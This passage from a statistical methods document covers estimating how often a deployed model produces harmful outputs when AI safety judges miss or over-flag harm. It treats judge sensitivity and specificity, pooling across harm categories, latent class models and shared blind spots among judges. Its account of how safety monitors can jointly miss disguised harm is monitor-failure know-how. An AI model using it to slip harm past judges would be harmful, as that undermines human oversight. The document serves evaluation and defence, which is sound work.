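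The effect on the harm rate can be large. Suppose that live sensitivity is either 0.60 or 0.95 and live specificity either 0.98 or 1, with each value equally probable before the flags arrive. This table assumes a known flag rate of 3% and a flat prior on the harm rate:

| Relationship between the error rates | Possible harm rates | Chance that the harm rate exceeds 4% |
|---|---|---|
| One rises when the other falls | 1.1% or 5.0% | 61% |
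| Independent | 1.1%, 1.7%, 3.2% or 5.0% | 30% |
| Both rise or fall together | 1.7% or 3.2% | 0% |

The separate priors on sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three rows. Lower sensitivity and higher specificity both raise the implied harm rate, so the effects of changes in sensitivity and specificity add up when the two move in opposite directions and partly cancel when they move together.

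Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis*, object that independent beta priors ignore the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. They construct joint distributions in which each rate still has a beta distribution but the two are negatively correlated. One construction draws three independent quantities, U₁, U₂ and U₃, from gamma distributions. The ratios U₁/(U₁ + U₃) and U₂/(U₂ + U₃) tend to rise and fall together because they share U₃. Subtracting one of the ratios from 1 makes the correlation negative.

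A negative correlation between sensitivity and specificity is appropriate if the main doubt is about the judge's threshold, but not if it is about the judge's general ability. The developer can separate the two with a model in which the judge scores every output and flags those above a threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow normal curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 put the centres 3.17 standard deviations apart. If only the threshold is then raised, until the false-positive rate is 0.5%, sensitivity falls to 0.72 and the implied harm rate is 3.5%. If it is lowered until the false-positive rate is 2%, sensitivity rises to 0.87 and the implied harm rate is 1.2%. The developer can put independent priors on the threshold and the distance between the curves, and the model will then determine how sensitivity and specificity depend on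 each other. A language-model judge may have no explicit threshold, but an instruction such as "flag if in doubt" has a similar effect.

Data on how sensitivity and specificity vary together are hard to find. Gelman and Carpenter could not estimate this dependence for the antibody test because some studies had measured only sensitivity and others only specificity. To estimate it for an AI judge, the developer would need several tests of the judge, each including both harmful and harmless outputs.

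### Published accuracy figures as anchors

Results for other judges can suggest where to centre a prior. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges of safety violations that were tested at Meta. On 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which were violations, one judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the other had a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92.

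Such figures are more useful for sensitivity than for specificity. The Meta results suggest that the developer should allow for live sensitivities well below 0.80. The false-positive rates of the two Meta judges are 15% and 8%, compared with 0.8% for the judge in the Ash audit. A difference of just one percentage point would halve the developer's estimate. Neither Meta rate is possible for a judge that flags only 3% of its traffic. Differences in how harm is defined and how difficult the test cases are could explain much of the variation.

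Many published figures for judges' sensitivity and specificity come from tasks other than detecting harm. Lee and colleagues, for example, estimated theirs from agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, but a judge's ability to predict preferences is weak evidence of how often it will miss a harmful reply. Often no figure is available. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed papers on measuring language models' uncertainty and found that only 14 of the 61 that used automated judges had checked them against human labels.

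A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to set priors for its sensitivity and specificity, because it averages the two with weights that depend on how common harm was in the test set. In the Meta test, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.57 had an accuracy of 90%, while the one with a sensitivity of 0.76 had an accuracy of 85%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the simple average of sensitivity and specificity, because it does not depend on the mix of cases. It works well for comparing models, as they do, because a false-positive rate that is the same for both models cancels when one flag rate is subtracted from the other. But balanced accuracy is just a rescaled Youden's J, so a developer estimating a single model's harm rate still needs sensitivity and specificity separately.

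A judge's stated confidence is no substitute for measured sensitivity and specificity. If a judge gives 95% confidence in a flag, that is at best the probability that the flagged output is harmful, which, unlike sensitivity, depends on how common harm is. Stated confidence may also be unreliable. Ilia and Aziz compared seven measures of models' confidence in their own answers to factual questions. Stated confidence was best at separating right from wrong answers for one Llama model, but fourth best for a smaller Llama model on the same questions. The developer would have to check stated confidence against human labels before using it in a prior, and those labels could measure sensitivity and specificity directly. If the judge covers several kinds of harm, its measured accuracy on the other kinds may be a better basis for the prior.

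## Pooling judge accuracy across harm categories

The developer's 200 harmful validation outputs contain several kinds of harm, and the judge may catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose the judge gives a separate verdict on each of six categories. People have labelled 90 examples of violence but only 5 of dangerous medical advice and none of help with weapons. The developer can estimate sensitivity separately for each category, use the overall 160/200 for all of them, or combine the two by partial pooling:

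| Category | Caught | Separate | Shared | Partly pooled | 95% range, partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 76 of 90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Sexual content | 49 of 60 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Fraud | 22 of 30 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Self-harm | 11 of 15 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Medical advice | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53–0.87 |
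| Weapons | no examples | none | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.94 |

Partial pooling treats each category's sensitivity as a draw from a common distribution. A full analysis learns the centre and spread of that distribution from the labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table fixes it at Beta(16, 4), which has a mean of 0.80 and counts as much as 20 labelled outputs. If the judge catches c of n examples, the estimate becomes

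(16 + c)/(20 + n) = [20/(20 + n)]·0.80 + [n/(20 + n)]·(c/n)

The common mean gets 80% of the weight for medical advice, so pooling raises the accuracy estimate there from 0.40 (2 of 5) to 0.72. For violence it gets only 18%, so the estimate of 0.84 (76 of 90) hardly changes.

Suppose people confirm that 18 of the flagged conversations contain dangerous medical advice. Dividing 18 by the sensitivity gives a total of 45 such conversations with the separate estimate, about 23 with the shared one and 25 with the pooled one. The separate estimate of sensitivity is also very uncertain. With a flat prior, its 95% range is 0.12 to 0.78, which corresponds to totals from 23 to about 150.

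### How much accuracy varies

The shared estimate would be good enough if the judge caught every kind of harm about equally often, but tests of current judges show large differences. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports its developers' own test of a guard model (a classifier that screens another model's replies) on 29,053 responses in 17 languages. The paper's counts imply that the guard caught about 92.5% of harmful responses overall. It caught 95.4% of them in English and 77.8% in Hindi, its weakest language. The benchmark has the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so a different mix of topics cannot explain the gap.

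The absolute figures are less certain. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that this benchmark labels many harmless items as harmful, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", which inflates the number of apparent misses. But the newer guard's developers generated some of its training data from failures on the benchmark, so its results are probably better than they would be on fresh data.

Accuracy also differs between kinds of harm. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven judges with reference labels on Chinese safety questions in seven risk categories. When the researchers transformed the questions, disagreement rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. Disagreement was highest in the "Other" category, followed by sexual and vulgar content. These rates combine misses with false alarms, so the developer could not use them directly as sensitivities.

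Verdict rates are even harder to interpret. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, every language-model judge rated fewer than 10% of violence queries as safe, but the judges rated most queries in the OPMISUSE category as safe. The judges may miss most of the harm in OPMISUSE, or that category may contain less harm than the violence category.

Differences between judges can be larger than any of these. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labeled completions. Three were language models with sensitivities from 0.06 to 0.65, and the fourth was a dedicated classifier with a sensitivity of 0.97. *AICompanionBench* (2026) found false-positive rates from 3% to 90% among 20 model configurations that judged conversations with AI companions. A common distribution wide enough to cover such results would give almost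 no information about another judge. The developer should therefore pool data across the categories of a single judge rather than pool published results from different judges.

### The model on the logit scale

The full model uses log-odds, logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)], which turn a rate between 0 and 1 into a number without limits. For category k, let the judge catch yₖ of nₖ harmful outputs and pass zₖ of mₖ outputs without that harm. Then

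yₖ ~ Binomial(nₖ, Seₖ) and zₖ ~ Binomial(mₖ, Spₖ)

logit(Seₖ) = μ₁ + aₖ and logit(Spₖ) = μ₀ + bₖ

(aₖ, bₖ) ~ bivariate normal, with means 0, standard deviations τ₁ and τ₀, and correlation ρ

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the centres for sensitivity and specificity, and τ₁ and τ₀ are the spreads between categories. If τ₁ is zero, every category has the same sensitivity. If τ₁ is very large, the model estimates each category's sensitivity nearly separately.

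The developer has far more data on specificity than on sensitivity, because each of the 1,000 harmless outputs can reveal a false positive in any of the six categories. But harm is rarer in each category than overall, so small differences in the false-positive rate matter more. If 0.25% of conversations contain dangerous medical advice, a false-positive rate of 0.25% in that category would roughly double its flag rate.

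As with live traffic, ρ is negative if the judge flags some categories more readily than others, and positive if some are harder to classify. *SingGuard* (2026) notes the first pattern across languages, where several guard models flag too little outside English and so have few false alarms but many misses.

The United Nations uses a model of this kind to correct death records. *Estimating maternal mortality using data from national civil registration vital statistics systems* (Peterson, Chou and colleagues, 2019) estimates how accurately national registers identify maternal deaths, with countries in place of harm categories. The data covered 33 countries, and the model lets each country's accuracy drift over time. It uses a modified logit to keep sensitivity above 0.1 and specificity above 0.95, so it combines pooling with hard limits.

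They estimated a typical sensitivity of 0.586 and a between-country spread of 1.16 on the transformed scale. These imply that an unchecked register's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.93. The estimated correlation, ρ, was −0.10, with an 80% interval from −0.36 to 0.18. It was hard to estimate because only 18 of the 221 observations, from 4 countries, counted both missed maternal deaths and deaths wrongly recorded as maternal. With six categories, the developer would learn even less about ρ and should try several values.

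Peterson and colleagues also tested the model's predictions on observations left out of the fit, and the 80% prediction intervals contained about 80% of these observations. However, they left out random observations or the latest one from each country, rather than whole countries. To test predictions for a category without labels, such as weapons, the developer should leave out one whole category at a time.

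The same structure can handle harm and language together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) had people check a judge in five harm categories and ten languages. Estimating all 50 combinations separately would need many labels. A model with one effect per category and one per language has only 15 effects, but it assumes that each language changes the judge's sensitivity by the same amount, in log-odds, for every harm category.

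Some models called hierarchical do not pool accuracy. Ilia and Aziz apply the flag-rate equation to each answer, using human labels to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. But they give each automated judge's sensitivity and specificity separate flat Beta(1, 1) priors, so one judge's results don't directly influence another's. They had about 100 labelled answers for each combination of dataset and answering model, and found this enough to separate good judges from bad ones. A flat prior would be much less suitable for a category with five labels.

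### The prior on the spread

The choice of spread determines how far the developer trusts the other categories. This table keeps the centre at a sensitivity of 0.80 and varies τ₁:

| Spread τ₁ | 95% range for a category without labels | Estimate after 2 of 5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.60–0.91 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.36–0.97 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.07–0.995 | 0.48 |

The developer cannot tell from its labels which row is right. Even if the judge had the same sensitivity in all five labelled categories, differences as large as those in the first table would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. More labels per category would help only to a limited extent, because there are only five categories. Even if the developer knew all five sensitivities exactly, a 95% confidence interval for τ₁ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the standard deviation of their log-odds. With 33 groups,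 as in the maternal-death data, it would run from 0.8 to 1.3 times the standard deviation.

The centre, μ₁, is uncertain for the same reason. Even with unlimited labels in each of C categories, its standard error is τ₁/√C, or 0.45 if τ₁ is 1 and there are five categories. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) gives the same limit for pooling repeated guesses from several language models. Asking one model more often cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between models.

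With so few categories, the prior on τ₁ matters a great deal. Peterson and colleagues used a half-normal distribution with scale 1 (the positive half of a standard normal curve), which gives a 68% probability to spreads below 1 and 5% to spreads above 2. The developer can check this choice against published results. The gap between English and Hindi in *HaloGuard 2.0* is about 1.8 in log-odds. In 17 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest differ by 3.6 standard deviations on average, so that gap suggests a spread of at least about 0.5. A prior concentrated near zero would be hard to defend because it would in effect bring back the shared estimate.

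Cross-validation is another way to choose between separate and pooled estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used it in a trial with only five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted models that estimated each task's effect separately and models that pooled the effects, then chose a pooled model based on how well it predicted individual results left out of the fit. The developer's cross-validation results would mostly reflect violence and sexual content, which supply 150 of the 200 labels, and would give little evidence about medical advice.

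### Exchangeability and the category where the judge fails

Partial pooling assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the labels, the developer has no reason to expect the judge to be less accurate on one category than on another. The estimate for weapons depends entirely on this assumption, because the developer has no examples of that harm.

The developer often has some evidence about which categories are harder to judge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in 28 languages that found language-model judges had difficulty with harm that depends on context, especially microaggressions and bias. *AICompanionBench* also reports difficulty with implicit categories. Dangerous medical advice in a calm, helpful tone may be harder to detect than a violent threat, so a common distribution based mainly on violence and sexual content could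 overestimate the judge's accuracy on medical advice.

Pooling can then hide the category where the judge fails. Suppose the judge misses all five examples of dangerous medical advice. With a Beta(16, 4) prior, the estimated sensitivity is still 16/25, or 0.64, and the probability that the true sensitivity is below 0.50 is only 8%. If the true sensitivity were 0.20, the developer would typically need more than 20 examples before the estimate fell below 0.50. At that sensitivity, the 18 confirmed flags would correspond to about 90 conversations with dangerous medical advice, not 25.

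*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is more optimistic about detecting such failures. It pools a judge's calibration across scoring rubrics because five human scores are too few to determine a rubric's slope, the strength of the relationship between the judge's scores and people's. If a rubric's posterior gives substantial probability to a slope below about 0.3, the paper recommends investigating the judge's prompt, since no later correction can help. This warning is useful for rubrics with many human scores, but with only five, the posterior depends so much on the other rubrics that it can look normal even when the judge has failed.

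One remedy is to include what the developer knows as a category feature:

logit(Seₖ) = μ₁ + β·xₖ + aₖ

Here xₖ is 1 for implicit harms and 0 for explicit ones, so categories need to be exchangeable only within each type. If implicit harms had an average sensitivity of 0.50 and the common distribution still had the weight of 20 outputs, a category in which the judge caught 2 of 5 harmful outputs would have an estimated sensitivity of (10 + 2)/(20 + 5), or 0.48. However, six categories provide little evidence about β, and features that seem relevant may not predict accuracy. Peterson and colleagues tried five features, including national income and the completeness of the register, and dropped them all because none was meaningfully related to accuracy.

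A distribution with heavier tails can help when the developer does not know which category will be the exception. For example, each category might have a 90% chance of following Beta(16, 4) and a 10% chance of being an exception whose sensitivity could equally well be anything from 0 to 1:

| Caught out of 5 | Estimate with Beta(16, 4) | Estimate with 10% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
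| 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

When the judge misses all five, the probability that the category is an exception rises from 10% to 93%, and the estimate stops following the other categories. The estimate for violence hardly changes. The drawback is that the range for weapons widens from 0.60–0.94 to about 0.25–0.94, although the wider range seems fairer for a category that nobody has tested.

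*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applies a similar idea to differences between judges. It weights each judge by how closely its scores follow an estimate of each item's quality. It uses a regularised horseshoe prior, which pulls the weights of uninformative judges towards zero but allows informative judges to keep large ones. A common log-normal prior would pull all the weights towards one typical value.

Sometimes it is better not to pool. In *A hierarchical Bayesian model for estimating age-specific COVID-19 infection fatality rates*, Pugh, Levin and colleagues (2023) combined surveys from 26 locations that used 13 different antibody tests. They assumed that each test was equally accurate wherever it was used, but they did not pool accuracy between tests, partly because the tests looked for different antibodies. Some tests had as few as 29 known positive samples, so they used informative priors instead.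 The developer has a similar reason not to pool if a separate classifier handles each kind of harm. Pooling is easier to justify if one model applies one set of instructions to every category, because its errors are more likely to have common causes.

### How pooled harm rates can distort specificity

The developer may also want to pool the harm rates across topics, languages and types of user. Kuh and colleagues pooled prevalence in a similar way in the Melbourne antibody survey. As they added donor characteristics to the model, the pooling lowered the test's estimated specificity, and with it the estimated prevalence.

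The judge's false-positive rate on the validation set was 3 in 800. At that rate, about 18 of the survey's 77 positives would be false, and the corrected prevalence would be about 1.3%. If specificity were 99.2% instead of 99.6%, about 38 would be false and the estimate would drop to about 0.9%.

Kuh and colleagues first ruled out the tendency of some regression methods to underestimate rare events as the cause of the downward trend, because a model without test error showed no such trend. They then simulated surveys of 4,000 people with a true prevalence of 1% and up to five variables of 20 levels each. The prevalence estimates stayed close to 1% however many variables they added when they treated specificity as known, but were too low and fell as they added variables when the model estimated specificity from validation samples. The bias was worse with small validation sets.

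They attribute the bias to feedback between the two parts of the model. Weak priors on many effects allow each subgroup's infection rate to be close to 0% or 100%, and the average of many such rates tends to be near 50%. Each added variable therefore concentrated the prior on overall prevalence more tightly around middling values, far from the 1.6% of samples that tested positive. As the model grew, the estimated share testing positive stayed about the same, but false positives made up more of it.

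The developer has 1,000 harmless validation outputs, not many more than the 800 samples in Melbourne, so a model with effects for 50 topics and 17 languages might estimate a low harm rate mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the judge's specificity. Refitting the model with specificity fixed at several values would reveal this, and doing so removed the downward trend in the Melbourne data. The developer can also simulate the overall harm rate from the priors before using any of the judge's flags, and choose tighter priors if adding variables pushes the simulated rate towards 50%. Labelling more harmless outputs also helps, because a large enough validation set stopped extra predictors from increasing the bias in the simulations.

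## Several judges without reference labels

If several judges read the same conversations, a developer may be able to estimate how often each judge errs from the pattern of agreement between them, without any human labels. Latent class models do this by treating the true label of each conversation as unobserved and estimating the harm rate together with every judge's sensitivity and specificity.

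Judges can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. The classic models rule this out by assuming conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a conversation is harmful, one judge's verdict does not help us predict another's. Under this assumption, only the true label can make two judges agree more often than chance, so their agreement measures how well they detect harm.

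### Counting unknowns against data

Two judges can produce four patterns of verdicts: both flag a conversation, only judge 1 does, only judge 2 does, or neither does. The four proportions add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. Under conditional independence, the share that both judges flag is

θ·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

and the other patterns have similar formulas. They contain five unknowns, the harm rate and two error rates for each judge, which three proportions cannot determine. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the count for larger panels:

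| Judges | Free proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Three judges are the smallest panel that gives as many independent proportions as the model has unknowns. Four judges give six more proportions than unknowns, and the developer can use these extra proportions to test whether the model fits.

A method Hui and Walter published in 1980 needs only two judges, provided both read conversations from two populations, such as new and established users. Each population gives three free proportions, and the resulting six match the number of unknowns, which are two harm rates and four error rates. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests*, a study of cattle in Cameroon, lists the method's assumptions. The populations must have different harm rates, each judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both,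 and the judges must err independently given the true label.

### Solving for the harm rate with three judges

Let D equal 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and let Yⱼ equal 1 if judge j flags it. Judge j has flag rate pⱼ and Youden's index Jⱼ, so

Yⱼ − pⱼ = Jⱼ(D − θ) + eⱼ

where eⱼ is the judge's error, which averages zero among harmful conversations and also among harmless ones. Now multiply the deviations of two judges and average over all conversations. Under conditional independence, every term that contains an error averages to zero. The covariance of the two judges' verdicts is therefore

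cᵢⱼ = θ(1 − θ)JᵢJⱼ

Doing the same with all three judges gives the third central moment:

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

Each J appears twice in the product of the three covariances and twice in T², so dividing one by the other removes the judges' accuracy altogether:

T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

The left side, which we call r, depends only on the verdicts. Since (1 − 2θ)² = 1 − 4θ(1 − θ), we get θ(1 − θ) = 1/(r + 4), a quadratic equation for the harm rate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) prove the result in this form in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives closed formulas for three medical tests and states that these formulas have no basis if conditional independence fails.

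Suppose the developer adds two judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, to the one in the running example, and all three err independently. Of the 10,000 conversations, we expect all three judges to flag 130, exactly two to flag 100, exactly one to flag 311 and none to flag 9,459. Each covariance is 0.0154 and T is 0.01155, so r is 36.5 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.0247. The quadratic has two solutions, 2.5% and 97.5%.

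The second solution is again the mirror image with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped, which replaces θ by 1 − θ and reverses the sign of every J. The covariances stay the same because each contains two J's, and T stays the same because the sign change from its three J's cancels the sign change in 1 − 2θ. If we require every J to be positive, a positive T means that θ is below one half, which leaves 2.5%. Knowing that one judge is better than chance is enough, because positive covariances mean that all the J's have the same sign.

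With θ known, the accuracy of each judge follows:

J₁ = √[c₁₂c₁₃ / (θ(1 − θ)c₂₃)] and Sp₁ = 1 − p₁ + θJ₁

Sensitivity is then J₁ + 1 − Sp₁.

With 10,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the harm rate would be about 2.2% to 2.9%. The interval based on one judge and 1,200 human labels was 1.6% to 3.4%. If the independence assumption were true, two extra judges would therefore narrow the interval more than all the labels did.

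The formula also works on real data. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three found it in 34 men, exactly two in 42, exactly one in 103 and none in 1,513. From the full set of patterns, the formula gives a prevalence of 5.4%, the same as their maximum-likelihood estimate. Taking the majority opinion as the truth gives 4.5%. The estimated sensitivities run from 0.64 to 0.77, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between two of the readers. The data can't be used to check this, because they supply only seven numbers to estimate seven unknowns.

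### Two judges and two populations

The covariance formula also shows how Hui and Walter's design works. Let Δ be the difference between the two populations' harm rates. Each judge's flag rate differs between the populations by J·Δ, so the product of the two judges' differences is J₁J₂Δ². Dividing each population's covariance by this product leaves θ(1 − θ)/Δ², which gives two equations for the two harm rates. If the harm rates are equal, Δ is zero and the second population only repeats the information in the first.

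The requirement that each judge be equally accurate in both groups is harder to meet. Suppose the harm rate is 2.5% among established users and 10% among new ones, and two judges have the accuracy of the running example in both groups. The equations then recover both rates. But if new users' harmful conversations are harder to recognise, and each judge catches only 70% of them, the equations give 3.7% and 11.1%. They also put each judge's sensitivity at 0.66, below its true value in either group. The equations still fit the data perfectly, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

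*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the method to machine-learning classifiers on tumour data, using flat priors and no labels. It estimated one classifier's two error rates well, at 0.101 and 0.453 against true values of 0.132 and 0.451. Its estimates of the share of malignant tumours in the two populations were further off, at 82% and 4% against true shares of 64% and 12%.

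Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses an application to 411 American criminal trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. Using burglary and car theft as the two populations, Gastwirth and Sinclair estimated that judges convicted innocent defendants at a rate of zero, but the standard error was 0.399, so the data were compatible with almost any plausible rate.

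If the developer has only two judges and one population, the data are not enough without prior information. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) handles this case with a Bayesian version of the model, which requires enough prior knowledge of the classifiers or the prevalence.

### Larger panels and the Dawid–Skene model

The version for many raters goes back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 analysed how five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Their method, the EM algorithm, alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters' accuracy. For a panel of AI judges, it works as follows:

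1. Give each conversation a starting probability of being harmful, for example from the majority vote.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and calculate the harm rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity from them.
3. Use the new error rates and Bayes' rule to update the probability for each conversation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the three-judge example, the algorithm's final estimates would be a 97% chance of harm for a conversation with two flags and an 8% chance for a conversation with one. A majority vote treats these as 100% and 0%, so it gives a harm rate of 2.3% instead of 2.5%. The gap would be larger if the judges differed in accuracy, because the algorithm gives more weight to verdicts from more accurate judges. The raters can also include both models and people, none of them error-free.

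Walter and Irwig suggest three to five observers as a reasonable compromise between the information gained and the computation needed. Computation is now much less of a limit, but adding judges helps only if their errors remain independent.

### Shared blind spots

Language models are unlikely to satisfy conditional independence. Besides shared training data, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer point to distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and shared alignment procedures. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use the term "correlation collapse" for a panel that looks confident only because its members share a bias. In one of their tests, 17 judges graded answers to multiple-choice questions, and the majority was wrong on 23% of items. If 17 independent judges were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be wrong on only 4%.

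Shared errors make judges look more accurate than they are. Suppose that 453 of the developer's conversations are harmful, not 253. The other 200 contain a kind of harm that none of the three judges recognises, so each judge flags them at the same 1% rate as harmless conversations. The counts of verdicts would be exactly those of the earlier example. They would also be the same if only 153 conversations were harmful and another 100 were violent fiction that all three judges tend to mistake for real threats:

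| Explanation | Harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.5% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 200 harmful conversations that look harmless | 4.5% | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 100 harmless conversations that look harmful | 1.5% | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A latent class model that assumes independence gives the estimates in the top row in all three cases. In the middle row, the judges miss more than half of the harm, and the harm rate is above the developer's 4% limit. Adding more judges with the same blind spot would not help, because the model would still fit the data perfectly.

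According to Spencer, this happens because the model divides conversations by what the judges respond to, which may not be what the developer means by harm. He extends a result Uebersax published in 1988 to give conditions under which the model's estimates of both error rates can be too low but not too high. In the simplest case, the judges must be at least as good as chance at detecting the model's classes, and the true label must affect their verdicts only through those classes. The blind spot and the violent fiction both meet these conditions. The estimated harm rate can still be too high or too low, as the table shows.

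Spencer compares latent class estimates with reference results for three hearing tests given to 666 people:

| Test | False positives, model | False positives, reference | Misses, model | Misses, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six of the model's error rate estimates are too low, some by a factor of two or three. The model also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, but the rate by the reference standard was 42%.

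A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates shows the opposite error, an underestimate of prevalence. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked about failing grades in three different ways and compared the answers with official records. For two of the questions, the model estimated that 2.1% and 1.2% of graduates with a failing grade had not reported it, but the records showed 26.2% and 25.0%. These figures, which Spencer reports, imply that about 60% of the graduates had received a failing grade, while the model would suggest 45%. The model probably erred because graduates who hid or forgot a grade in one answer did the same in the others. If judges all miss the same disguised harm, the model would underestimate the harm rate in the same way.

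### Adding covariance terms

An analyst who suspects shared errors can put them into the model. Let aᵢⱼ be the covariance of two judges' verdicts among harmful conversations, and bᵢⱼ their covariance among harmless ones. The covariance across all conversations becomes

cᵢⱼ = θ(1 − θ)JᵢJⱼ + θ·aᵢⱼ + (1 − θ)·bᵢⱼ

Assuming conditional independence means setting a and b to zero and attributing all the agreement between the judges to their accuracy. With the 200 unrecognised conversations, the first term is 0.0084. The second term, which comes from the shared blind spot, is 0.0070, nearly half of the observed covariance of 0.0154.

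However, each pair of judges adds two unknowns. Three judges form three pairs, so the total rises from 7 unknowns to 13, but there are still only 7 free proportions. With four judges, there are 21 unknowns and 15 free proportions. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe this as negative degrees of freedom, meaning the data contain too little information for a unique estimate. Their algorithm limits the number of parameters.

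With five judges, the model has 31 unknowns and the data provide 31 independent frequencies, but only if no dependence involves three or more judges at once. A blind spot that all five judges share violates that condition. If we allow every form of dependence, the verdicts on harmful and harmless conversations can each follow any distribution, and the unknowns outnumber the frequencies by more than two to one, however many judges there are. Analysts also have to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1, and *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* notes that simple formulas for the necessary constraints rarely exist for more than two tests.

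Many analysts use random effects to save parameters. Each conversation has an unobserved difficulty that affects all the judges, and the model estimates how much difficulty varies. The analyst has to choose whether difficulty follows, for example, a bell curve or a few distinct types of conversation, and this choice affects the estimates.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right. Their large-sample results show that the problem is general and not only due to having too little data. The three rows of the blind-spot table are an extreme case, since they fit the verdicts equally well but give harm rates of 1.5%, 2.5% and 4.5%.

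*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, argues that conditional independence is sometimes reasonable and that an analyst with more than three tests can check it by adding correlation terms and seeing whether the fit improves. The study found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. But this check can detect only dependence that changes the fit. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Judges that all miss the same harms can also pass the check, because a model with independent errors already fits their verdicts.

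Even a wrong independence assumption may be better than trusting one judge completely. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, assuming independence when tests were dependent biased the estimates and produced intervals that missed the truth too often, but it was still much better than treating one imperfect test as error-free. Allowing for dependence between tests among positive cases reduced precision only slightly for the tests studied, so it may be worth doing even when researchers are unsure that the dependence exists.

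A few human labels can help more than a better model of dependence. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up study that reference results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates of accuracy insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. The developer could have people read 500 of the 9,459 conversations that no judge flagged. This sample will probably contain no harmful conversations if the judges' errors are independent, but about ten if every judge missed the same 200 harmful conversations.

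### Asking one judge ten times

A developer with only one judge might have it judge each conversation several times and treat the verdicts as coming from separate judges. If the verdicts were independent given the true label, three per conversation would be enough to estimate the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity. Zhang and Martinez tested this on their 52,500 verdicts, which came in sets of ten repeats and covered 250 answers and three prompts.

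The answers were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, N verdicts carry as much information as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. On the set with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, which is why ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81. The formula can never exceed 1/ρ, however large N is. For the judge with the highest correlation under the standard prompt, going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the value only from 1.116 to 1.123.

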